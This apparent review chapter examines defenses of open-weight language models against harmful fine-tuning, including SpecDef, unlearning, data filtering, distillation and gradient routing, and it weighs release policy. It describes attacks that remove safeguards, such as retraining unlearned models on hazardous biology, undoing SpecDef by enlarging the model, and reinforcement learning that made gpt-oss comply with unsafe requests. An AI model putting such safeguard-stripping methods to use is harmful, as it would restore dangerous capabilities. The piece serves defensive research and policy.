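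SAM fits this theory poorly because it flattens the loss surface, which lets an attacker take larger steps safely. Rosati and colleagues think simple flattening is unlikely to work for that reason, though they say a subtler version might give some resistance. Minor component unlearning, Xiao and colleagues' method, fits the theory better because it puts its changes in directions that retraining reverses slowly, like *u* in the example.

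### Raising curvature without changing the outputs

Many different sets of weights produce the same answers, so a developer can make a model harder to train without changing its answers. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. If the input is 1 and the desired output is *y*, the loss is (*ab* − *y*)²/2, and its curvature along *b* is *a*². Changing *a* from 1 to 100 and *b* from 1 to 0.01 keeps the output at 1 but raises this curvature from 1 to 10,000. The largest stable learning rate for *b* then falls from 2 to 0.0002.

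The singular values of a weight matrix are the amounts by which it stretches vectors in different directions, and they correspond to *a*. Rosati and colleagues prove that a network's largest curvature is at least the largest singular value of a weight matrix multiplied by factors that depend on the surrounding layers and on how well their directions line up.

Their defense, SpecDef, uses this. It picks a few layers, multiplies each one's largest singular values by a number α, and compensates elsewhere so that the outputs stay the same. It involves no training and took less than 15 seconds on a 20-billion-parameter model. Even when α was a billion, scores on MMLU and three other benchmarks changed by at most one point.

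SpecDef aims to prevent harmful retraining, not only slow it. Below some learning rate, training has no effect, probably in part because the computer rounds such small changes away. If the curvature is so high that training diverges at every larger rate, no usable rate is left. TAR's unstable early gradients may have stopped some attacks in a similar way, but SpecDef creates the instability on purpose and makes it far more severe.

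### How many steps each safeguard lasted

Rosati and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B models on WMDP biology and counted the steps until accuracy passed 60% or the model broke down. They considered a model broken down when its perplexity on ordinary text doubled. The table gives averages over three runs at one common learning rate. They applied SpecDef on top of ELM, with α = 10,000.

| Safeguard | Accuracy before retraining | Steps until 60% or breakdown | Final accuracy |
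|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 20 | 62.9% |
| ELM | 20.4% | 23 | 62.1% |
| RR | 25.1% | 23 | 61.0% |
| RMU | 25.9% | 30 | 63.4% |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 30 | 62.7% |
| NPO | 28.2% | 40 | 61.6% |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | 43 | 62.6% |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 | 63.8% |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 70 | 61.6% |
| SpecDef | 20.4% | 10 (broke down) | 19.1% |

The baseline, an undefended model, started at 48.2%, lower than in other papers, and took 20 steps to pass 60%. RMU delayed this by about ten steps and ELM by about three. With TAR, it took more than three times as many steps as the baseline, but still only 66.

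SAM barely improved on plain NPO, at 43 steps against 40. The counts seem to come from checks every ten steps, so this difference would mean that one run out of three lasted until the next check. At the highest learning rate the gap was wider, 63 steps against 46, but the individual runs varied too much to prove that SAM was better.

The results depended heavily on the learning rate. At the lowest rate, TAR was still at 30.7% when the test ended after 510 steps, and several other defenses also survived. A test at only that rate would have looked like a success. SpecDef failed at every rate in the full table. One other safeguard, a model trained from the start on data filtered to exclude hazardous biology, lasted 510 steps at the common rate.

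The multiplier, α, has to be large. In a separate test of harmful fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate, the undefended model took about 293 steps to pass the threshold. With α = 1,000, runs ended after about 33 steps with similar average harmfulness, and at least one of the three broke down. The larger gradients seem to have sped up training where it stayed stable. On a 20-billion-parameter model, α = 1,000 also failed to stop the attack reliably, while α = 10,000 broke the model in every run. Three optimizers that adjust for curvature did no better against SpecDef once α was high enough.

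### What an informed attacker can do

At high multipliers, SpecDef withstood every ordinary training run that Rosati and colleagues tried, but they then gave a two-part proof that it can't provide security.

The first part shows that only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. It assumes a feed-forward network with bounded inputs, whose other components, such as activation functions, don't stretch their inputs much or bend sharply. Rosati and colleagues extend the result to common architectures under further technical conditions.

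The second part gives the cost of undoing the defense. Let *M* be the largest singular value among the model's weight matrices. An attacker who knows how the defense works can reduce it to

$$M^{1/k}$$

at the price of a model about *k* times as large. If *M* is a million, doubling the model brings the largest singular value down to 1,000, and tripling it brings it down to 100. If the defender responds by raising *M* to a billion, the attacker reaches 1,000 by tripling the model instead of doubling it. The defender gains little by choosing an even larger multiplier.

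Rosati and colleagues tested the full attack on a 360-million-parameter model. SpecDef had already enlarged that model to 876 million parameters, and undoing SpecDef required enlarging it further, by about 4 times for α = 100,000 and 10 times for α = 10 million. On Llama-3.1-8B, they had only enough compute to test one altered layer, where the attack restored accuracy to above 60% within 30 to 130 steps.

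A tenfold slowdown is a real obstacle for someone with a single graphics card. But it would only make retraining Llama 3 8B take about as much compute as retraining a model with 80 billion parameters, which is not much bigger than the 70B version that people already fine-tune. The successful attacks on TAR used about a millionth of the compute that went into pretraining, so ten times as much would still be only about a hundred-thousandth.

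The theorem applies to any defense that works by slowing convergence. It doesn't rule out safeguards that leave the model without the harmful knowledge. It also assumes the attacker has some expertise, so slowing convergence could still deter people who can only run standard fine-tuning software, unless an expert shares a copy of the model with the defense removed.

### The burden on legitimate users

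Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef slows training on every kind of data, so a hospital adapting the model to its own records would face the same obstacle as someone seeking weapons knowledge. They suggest that slower training could still keep people from removing refusals by accident. This is true, but it would do so by preventing the harmless fine-tuning that causes those accidents.

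A better defense would slow only harmful training. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) try to do this by controlling the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest (*L* in the two-weight example). They add terms to pretraining that control this ratio, aiming for a model that is difficult to fine-tune on a harmful task but still useful for other tasks. Their analysis covers linear models, with experiments on some deeper networks, so the work is still far from language models. Harmful and legitimate tasks are also difficult to separate in biology, where both may use much the same text.

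SEAM interferes less with harmless fine-tuning. A Llama 2 model protected with SEAM learned four ordinary tasks about as well as the undefended model, scoring 17.3% against 18.8% on school mathematics and 89.7% against 90.0% on sorting news articles. After fine-tuning on sensitive but harmless questions, it wrongly refused 8% of safe requests, compared with 14% for the undefended model.

*Not All Change Is Damage* adds a training stage that reduces the recovery of unlearned knowledge. When applied to a Llama 3.2 3B model that had unlearned WMDP material with RMU, this stage also made the model better at learning to classify news articles. On a benchmark of invented facts, it still reduced recovery when the attacker retrained all the weights. These results are some evidence that a model can be made more resistant to harmful retraining without becoming harder to fine-tune for legitimate uses,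 at least compared with RMU, which is a weak baseline for both.

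## Keeping hazardous knowledge out during training

Unlearning mostly hides knowledge that the model has already stored during pretraining. Developers can instead remove hazardous text from the pretraining data, so that the model never learns from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered data.

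### How the filter works

Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture with more academic papers and question-answer pairs.

To build the filter, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers in the WMDP biology forget set, then check that each term was relevant to biological risks. They kept a term only if these papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their collection of biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, some as broad as "bioinformatics" and "viral evolution".

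The filter flags any document that contains at least two of the terms. The strong version deletes every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the web pages and 9.4% of the documents in the final mixture. The weak version treats the web pages the same way. In the final mixture, it passes flagged documents to a small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labeled examples, and deletes only those that the classifier rates as hazardous. This lowered the share removed from the final mixture to 5.0%.

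Both versions delete a lot of harmless text. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Screening took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, even with the classifier applied at both stages.

### What the filtered models know

Multiple-choice scores can overstate a model's knowledge. On WMDP biology, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made a harder version by removing 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. In another test, they hid the list of options, measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, and counted the most likely one as its choice.

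| Model | WMDP biology, all questions | Guessable questions removed | Options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 64.6% | 46.3% | |

With the options hidden, the strong-filter model did no better than guessing, so its higher scores on the other two tests may come mostly from clues in the options. Filtering lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.7 points.

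Llama's scores are much higher because Meta trained it on about 27 times as much text. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP biology.

### Ten thousand steps of retraining

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the unfiltered model protected with representation rerouting (RR), with or without latent adversarial training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid RR but didn't raise the filtered models' scores, as one would expect if those models had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

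This comparison is fair because all the models share an architecture and nearly all their training data. But O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR, which they considered too compute-intensive and delicate.

This attack ran for 20 times as many steps as the attacks in the revised TAR paper, but those used larger batches, so the step counts overstate how much harsher it was. It processed about 160,000 passages, compared with at most 64,000 for the earlier attacks.

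The attack was also cheap. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly $170 at $5 per chip-hour. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which assumed that price, filtered viral proteins out of the training data of models that predict protein sequences and estimated that one full attack cost about $50.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect the attacker's main obstacle to be getting good training data. This is plausible for truly dangerous material, but their own attack used published papers.

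### Tests by another group

Hossain and colleagues focused on refusals in TamperBench, so the main outside tests of the filtered models come from Domenic Rosati's group. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues retrained the strong-filter model in the same way as the unlearned Llama 3 models. At the highest learning rate, it took about 126 steps to pass 60% on WMDP biology, compared with 20 to 66 for the unlearned models and 10 for undefended Llama.

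The filtered model lasted longest of these, but its 126 steps are far fewer than 10,000. The training data probably explain much of the gap, because this attack used benchmark questions instead of papers, and training on questions teaches a model the answers in the form the test requires.

The comparison with Llama is also unfair to both sides. The filtered model started at 40.8%, closer to the 60% threshold than any of the unlearned models. But the unfiltered version of the same model had never reached 60%, whereas Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores above 70% before unlearning. The unfiltered version also failed to learn at the lower learning rates, so some of the apparent resistance may come from the base model rather than the filter.

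A better test is to attack the filtered and unfiltered versions side by side. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, using 293 training steps and three runs per model. On questions held out from the attack, the unfiltered model scored 60.0% and the strong-filter model scored 45.3%, so filtering seemed to help.

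Rosati and colleagues then rescaled some of the filtered model's weights in a way that leaves its outputs unchanged but alters how it responds to training, much as SpecDef does. The same attack now brought the model to 54.0%. When they made the opposite change to the unfiltered model, the attack brought it to only 42.7%, slightly below the original filtered model. They conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once such rescaling is taken into account.

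That claim seems too strong. The experiment compared a filtered model rescaled to learn faster with an unfiltered model in its original form, and an attacker might be able to speed up the unfiltered one too. Even after the rescaling, a gap of 6 points remained, although three runs are too few to be sure of it. The experiment also used plain gradient descent, and rescaling may matter less with optimizers that adjust the size of each update. Still, it shows that the measured advantage of filtering depends on details unrelated to what the model knows.

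Their theoretical argument bears on Deeb and Roger's definition of deletion, under which the weights must carry no information about a fact. Take a model that predicts *ax*, where *x* is 1 or −1 and the right answer is always *x*. If *a* is 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2$$

and its gradient at *a* = 0 is −1, so a single step of size 1 moves *a* to 1 and makes every prediction correct. A language model with a good grasp of general biology could likewise have no hazardous facts and still learn them quickly. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can slow an attack, but removing information doesn't guarantee that it will.

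### What filtering can't prevent

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding RR to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can look up the right passage may gain little from the model anyway. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable current defenses but advises against relying on it alone, for reasons like this.

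Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behavior. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder than an unfiltered version to fine-tune into answering harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. Complying with a harmful request doesn't require rare facts, so there may be no small set of documents whose removal would prevent it.

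The largest obstacle to filtering for existing models is that it has to happen before pretraining, so they would have to be retrained from scratch. Training one of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 15,600 H100 GPU-hours. Llama 3 8B took 1.3 million, and Meta would need about that many again to produce a filtered version.

### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities that another model, the teacher, gives to each possible next token. Unlike filtering, it can start from a finished model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested it as a way to make unlearning permanent.

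Lee and colleagues first trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They used the English-only model as the standard for a model without Korean, and trained two students to match its outputs, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both students learned to behave almost exactly like the English-only model. But when fine-tuned on Korean, the formerly bilingual student relearned it quickly, while the student that started from random weights took about as long to learn it as the English-only model did.

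A real developer has no such perfect teacher, so Lee and colleagues used unlearned models as teachers. A student that starts from random weights copies the teacher's behavior without access to the knowledge still stored in the teacher's weights. Such students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The results were worse when unlearning had damaged the teacher. On arithmetic, for example, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep, compared with 80% for a method that maximizes entropy.

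Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. To save computation, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which only partly randomizes the unlearned model before distilling:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha \beta N$$

*N* is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old model is destroyed. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 that draws a noise value of 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212. The damaged model is then trained to imitate the unlearned one until it has regained most of its useful abilities. Larger values of α make relearning the hazardous knowledge slower but require more distillation.

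On the language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as perfect filtering did. It used 60% to 80% as much computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. If the same proportion of computation held for Llama 3 8B, the method would take roughly 0.8 to 1 million GPU-hours.

The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed relearning of WMDP biology and cybersecurity, but it lowered MMLU by nearly 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to too little distillation, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. They didn't test Llama 3.

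### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering depends on finding the hazardous documents, and the model still learns from any that are missed. To limit the damage, gradient routing lets hazardous text update only a chosen part of the network, which the developer later deletes. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tested this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters by routing 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small set of MLP units. After deletion and a very weak attack, which briefly retrained the model on just two hazardous examples, the loss was 0.182 higher on hazardous biology papers but only 0.032 higher on general text.

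*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method with selective gradient masking, which sorts the training text into three groups. Text labeled hazardous updates only the removable weights. Some text labeled safe trains the model with those weights set to zero, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole network normally. After training, the developer permanently sets the removable weights to zero.

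Hazardous text that escapes labeling tends to update the removable weights too, because the model already uses them for that subject. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove, and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabeled. After they deleted the removable weights, the model performed about as well on Spanish as one trained normally on 965,000 tokens of it.

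They also trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to bring its loss on biology articles back to normal, compared with 50 steps for RMU. It took 325 steps when only biology had been filtered out of the training data, and 350 when medicine, chemistry and environmental science had been filtered out as well. Masking was therefore about as durable as strict filtering and kept more knowledge of the neighboring subjects, but it slowed general learning by 5% to 6%. These models are too small to score meaningfully on WMDP, so nobody can yet compare the method directly with the Llama 3 results.

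### Suppressing a subject throughout pretraining

Filtering can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical tokens, which suppressed medical ability with less harm to other abilities than document filtering caused. For their largest models, they report that token filtering made training 7,000 times less compute-efficient at improving performance on medical text.

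That figure doesn't measure resistance to fine-tuning, which Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found to be much lower in their paper *DETER*. They pretrained models with up to 1 billion parameters and counted how many tokens of medical papers each had to be fine-tuned on to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. At the largest size, a model trained with document-level filtering needed only about 100,000 tokens, and one trained with token-level filtering needed 230,000.

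The paper's own method, DETER, filters documents and also takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed text after every 50 ordinary training steps. This raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens. Gradient ascent often ruins a finished model, but here it did little harm to general ability, perhaps because the ordinary steps in between repaired the damage. DETER's advantage over filtering alone grew from 3-fold in the smallest model to 20-fold in the largest.

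The 100,000 tokens needed after filtering are consistent with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, which probably takes much less text than learning the facts needed to answer expert questions. But even DETER's 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain the model.

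## What tamper tests can tell a developer deciding whether to release weights

Enough retraining defeats every defense tested so far, including data filtering. Casper and colleagues expect this to stay true, and think that practical methods can only make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. A developer considering a release therefore needs to know how onerous it would be and for whom, which the label "tamper-resistant" doesn't indicate.

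### What a claim has to state

The TL-15 rating that Qi and colleagues cite is a good example for tamper tests to follow. It applies to safes that withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and a shop owner can compare that time with how long a guard takes to arrive. The rating is useful even though it doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks.

Tamper test results should name the modifications that the safeguard withstands. Most tests cover only fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues also list pruning (deleting weights), quantization (storing weights less precisely), merging with another model, and distillation, all of which can weaken a model's safety. Someone running their own copy may not need to change the weights at all. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that manipulating prompts or internal representations takes far fewer resources.

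The time limit corresponds to the attacker's budget, which papers report in inconsistent units. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report that their defenses resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while tests by other groups find that the best defenses resist around several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat this finding with both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger. If each step uses 32 examples, 300 steps cover 9,600 examples, so a developer who reports ten thousand examples and a tester who reports 300 steps could be describing attacks of about the same size. For TAR, at least, the gap is real, because Tamirisa and colleagues reduced their own claim from thousands of steps to hundreds.

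Money would be a better unit than training steps for measuring an attack. The 10,000-step attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models cost roughly $170, and Casper and colleagues note that attacks lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. "Resists 10,000 steps" sounds like a much more serious obstacle than "resists $170 of computing", though both describe the same result. The budget should also include training data and expertise, which may cost an attacker more than the computing.

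A claim also needs the worst result and the number of tries behind it. Suppose a tester runs an attack three times, as Tamirisa and colleagues did, and it fails each time. The attack's true success rate could still be as high as 63%, because an attack that succeeds that often has a 5% chance of failing three times in a row. After *n* failures, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

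If an attack fails in every test run, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 45% after five runs and 7% after 40. Even 7% isn't very reassuring, since an attacker who made 40 more runs at that rate would have a 95% chance of at least one success. These bounds also apply only to the attack that was tested. A real attacker would look for a better one, so Qi and colleagues ask for adaptive attacks, which testers design against the particular defense.

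Finally, the claim should include how much capability the attacker keeps, because an attacker who removes a safeguard by destroying the model's capabilities has gained nothing useful. One way to handle this is Hossain and colleagues' 10% limit on lost capability. That limit and their search for the most damaging settings bring their results close to a bounded claim.

These rules would greatly change the main result reported from TAR's revised biology tests. The published average after attack was 35.2%. A bounded claim would be that 500 steps of fine-tuning, with LoRA allowed, can bring the score back to 68%, and it would include how capable the model remained.

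### A release can't be recalled

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open weights as having "no undo button". In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. People were soon downloading it more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but has no way to reach the existing copies.

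A safeguard in released weights has to hold against every attack anyone invents for as long as the model is worth misusing, whereas a safeguard in a closed model only has to hold until the provider's next update. If each new attack independently has only a 2% chance of breaking the safeguard, the probability that it survives 100 attacks is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

Qi and colleagues published successful attacks on TAR sooner than that, four months after it appeared. In the meantime, the TAR team had replaced its flawed first biology model, but anyone who had downloaded that model still had it. This did no harm because it was a research model, but a dangerous model would have been available for two months before the correction.

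### Fine-tuning a model for harm before releasing it

Meta's reported red-teaming of Llama 3 did not include tampering. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticize developers for estimating harm by how often the released model refused unsafe prompts, and they include Llama 3 among their examples. A determined attacker would change the model first.

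Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to modify gpt-oss-120b as such an attacker would, and kept the resulting models inside the company. They assumed the attacker has technical expertise, good infrastructure and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is thousands of times the cost of the attack on the filtered models.

They first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers its trainer wants, to make gpt-oss comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and solve expert problems, such as finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 problems from hacking competitions.

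The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of dangerous capability. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It also remained worse than human experts at debugging protocols. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and no version of gpt-oss completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

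Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open models that attackers could already download. On most biology tests, at least one of these matched or nearly matched the original gpt-oss. The fine-tuned version was generally the strongest open model, and in tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached High in either field.

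The tests of TAR measured whether an attacker could remove a safeguard, while Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker would succeed and measured what the model could do afterwards. I expect few developers will find a sounder basis for releasing weights than the second kind of test, because it doesn't depend on a safeguard surviving attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The result depends on how much of the model's ability the researchers managed to bring out. They acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might make the model more capable. They didn't fine-tune the rival open models, but this makes gpt-oss look riskier by comparison.

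If developers judge each release only against existing models, a series of slightly more capable releases can reach a dangerous level without any one of them standing out. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk too.

This kind of test also supports a release only while the tampered model is too weak to be dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues, even small open models may reach the High capability level. They cite TAR and self-destructing models as examples of methods developers might then need. Tamper resistance would matter most for models that fail a worst-case test, where a mistaken claim of resistance would also do the most damage.

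### Few developers report such tests

Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten popular language models released in 2025, one from each of the ten organizations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tampering tests. None mentioned training for tamper resistance or a staged release, though six mentioned selecting training data for safety. Developers may do more than they publish, but outsiders can't evaluate undisclosed tests.

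Z.AI, a Chinese developer, released its model GLM-5.3 more gradually in 2026. It cited the model's dual-use risks and first had vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. Z.AI then broadened access and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, a safety organization. The framework calls worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step" before an open release, but its description of the GLM-5.3 evaluations doesn't mention any such tests.

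A staged release postpones the irreversible step of releasing the weights and gives a developer time to fix problems that early users find. Those users are less likely to discover that a model is vulnerable to tampering, because people who use it through the developer's servers usually can't change its weights. Some early testers would need the weights themselves to check for this.

### Official guidance

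The most detailed American guidance is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from NIST, the national standards agency. It recommends fine-tuning a model when measuring its dangerous capabilities, and accounting for any gap between the evaluators' resources and an attacker's. It also recommends that the team attacking the safeguards know at least as much about the model as a real attacker would, which for open weights includes every parameter.

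The draft lists unlearning and training models to resist later fine-tuning as possible safeguards, but advises developers to gather evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it. It also recommends a margin of safety, partly because attackers keep finding ways around safeguards after release. This advice fits the idea of a bounded claim, although developers still have to judge how large a budget to assume.

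The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI helps developers comply with the AI Act. Open-source models are generally exempt, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The exemption doesn't cover open models with "systemic risk", a category for the most powerful models. Their developers have to evaluate them, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. Gilbert + Tobin, another law firm, lists refusal training and phased access among the code's examples of mitigations. For open weights, phased access is more useful than refusal training, because fine-tuning on a handful of examples can remove refusals.

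*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires analyzing its potential harms under malicious fine-tuning. It also says that nobody yet knows how to estimate worst-case behavior rigorously, so a developer could use weak tests to satisfy a rule that simply required tampering tests.

### What a partial safeguard is worth

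A safeguard that an expert can remove may still stop other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) predicts that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but it describes highly motivated attackers as a remaining concern.

One expert can remove a safeguard and publish the resulting copy for everyone else to use. If the removal costs $10,000 and 1,000 people use the copy, the cost is $10 per person. This already happens with refusals, and Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards. It may happen less with hazardous biology, because fewer people have a reason to restore that knowledge and publish the result. But harmless fine-tuning can also restore unlearned knowledge, so someone could publish a model containing it without meaning to.

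The case for partial safeguards is stronger when the risk is accidental removal rather than attack. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service doesn't want to remove its refusals and won't go looking for a copy without them. Qi and colleagues count protection against this kind of accident as real progress, provided that developers don't present it as protection against attackers.

They also warn that flawed evaluations can create a false sense of security and affect decisions about policy and deployment. The harm a weak safeguard does depends largely on what the developer would have done without it. If the developer would have released the model anyway, the safeguard makes the model somewhat harder to tamper with and somewhat less capable. If the safeguard is the reason for the release, its failure exposes the public to a model that would otherwise have stayed closed. A cautious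 developer could therefore base its decision on the fully tampered model, as OpenAI did, and treat any tamper resistance as a bonus.

### Whether the research needed open weights

Outsiders found the flaws in these safeguards because the defenders had published their models. If the defenders had published only their results, the first TAR paper's claim of resistance to thousands of steps might still be accepted. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists such independent scrutiny among the main benefits of openness.

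But the dependence on random seeds, the unstable first steps and the collapse in school mathematics all appeared in a small model, with 8 billion parameters, that was far from the most capable of its time. The evidence is therefore a strong argument for releasing small defended models but only a weak one for releasing frontier models.

Tamper tests also need to cover large models, because removing refusals exposes more dangerous capability in them than in small ones, and hardly anyone has tested the defenses described above on models with more than 8 billion parameters. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study a model near the frontier.

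A developer could also have the safeguards tested without a public release by giving outside auditors full access to the weights before deciding. This would reveal problems while the developer could still act on them. But the developer would choose the auditors and set the terms, and Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently offer legal protection for good-faith safety testing. By contrast, Qi and colleagues could rerun the attacks on TAR without asking anyone's permission. Private audits would need guarantees of access and publication to be as good a check as public release.
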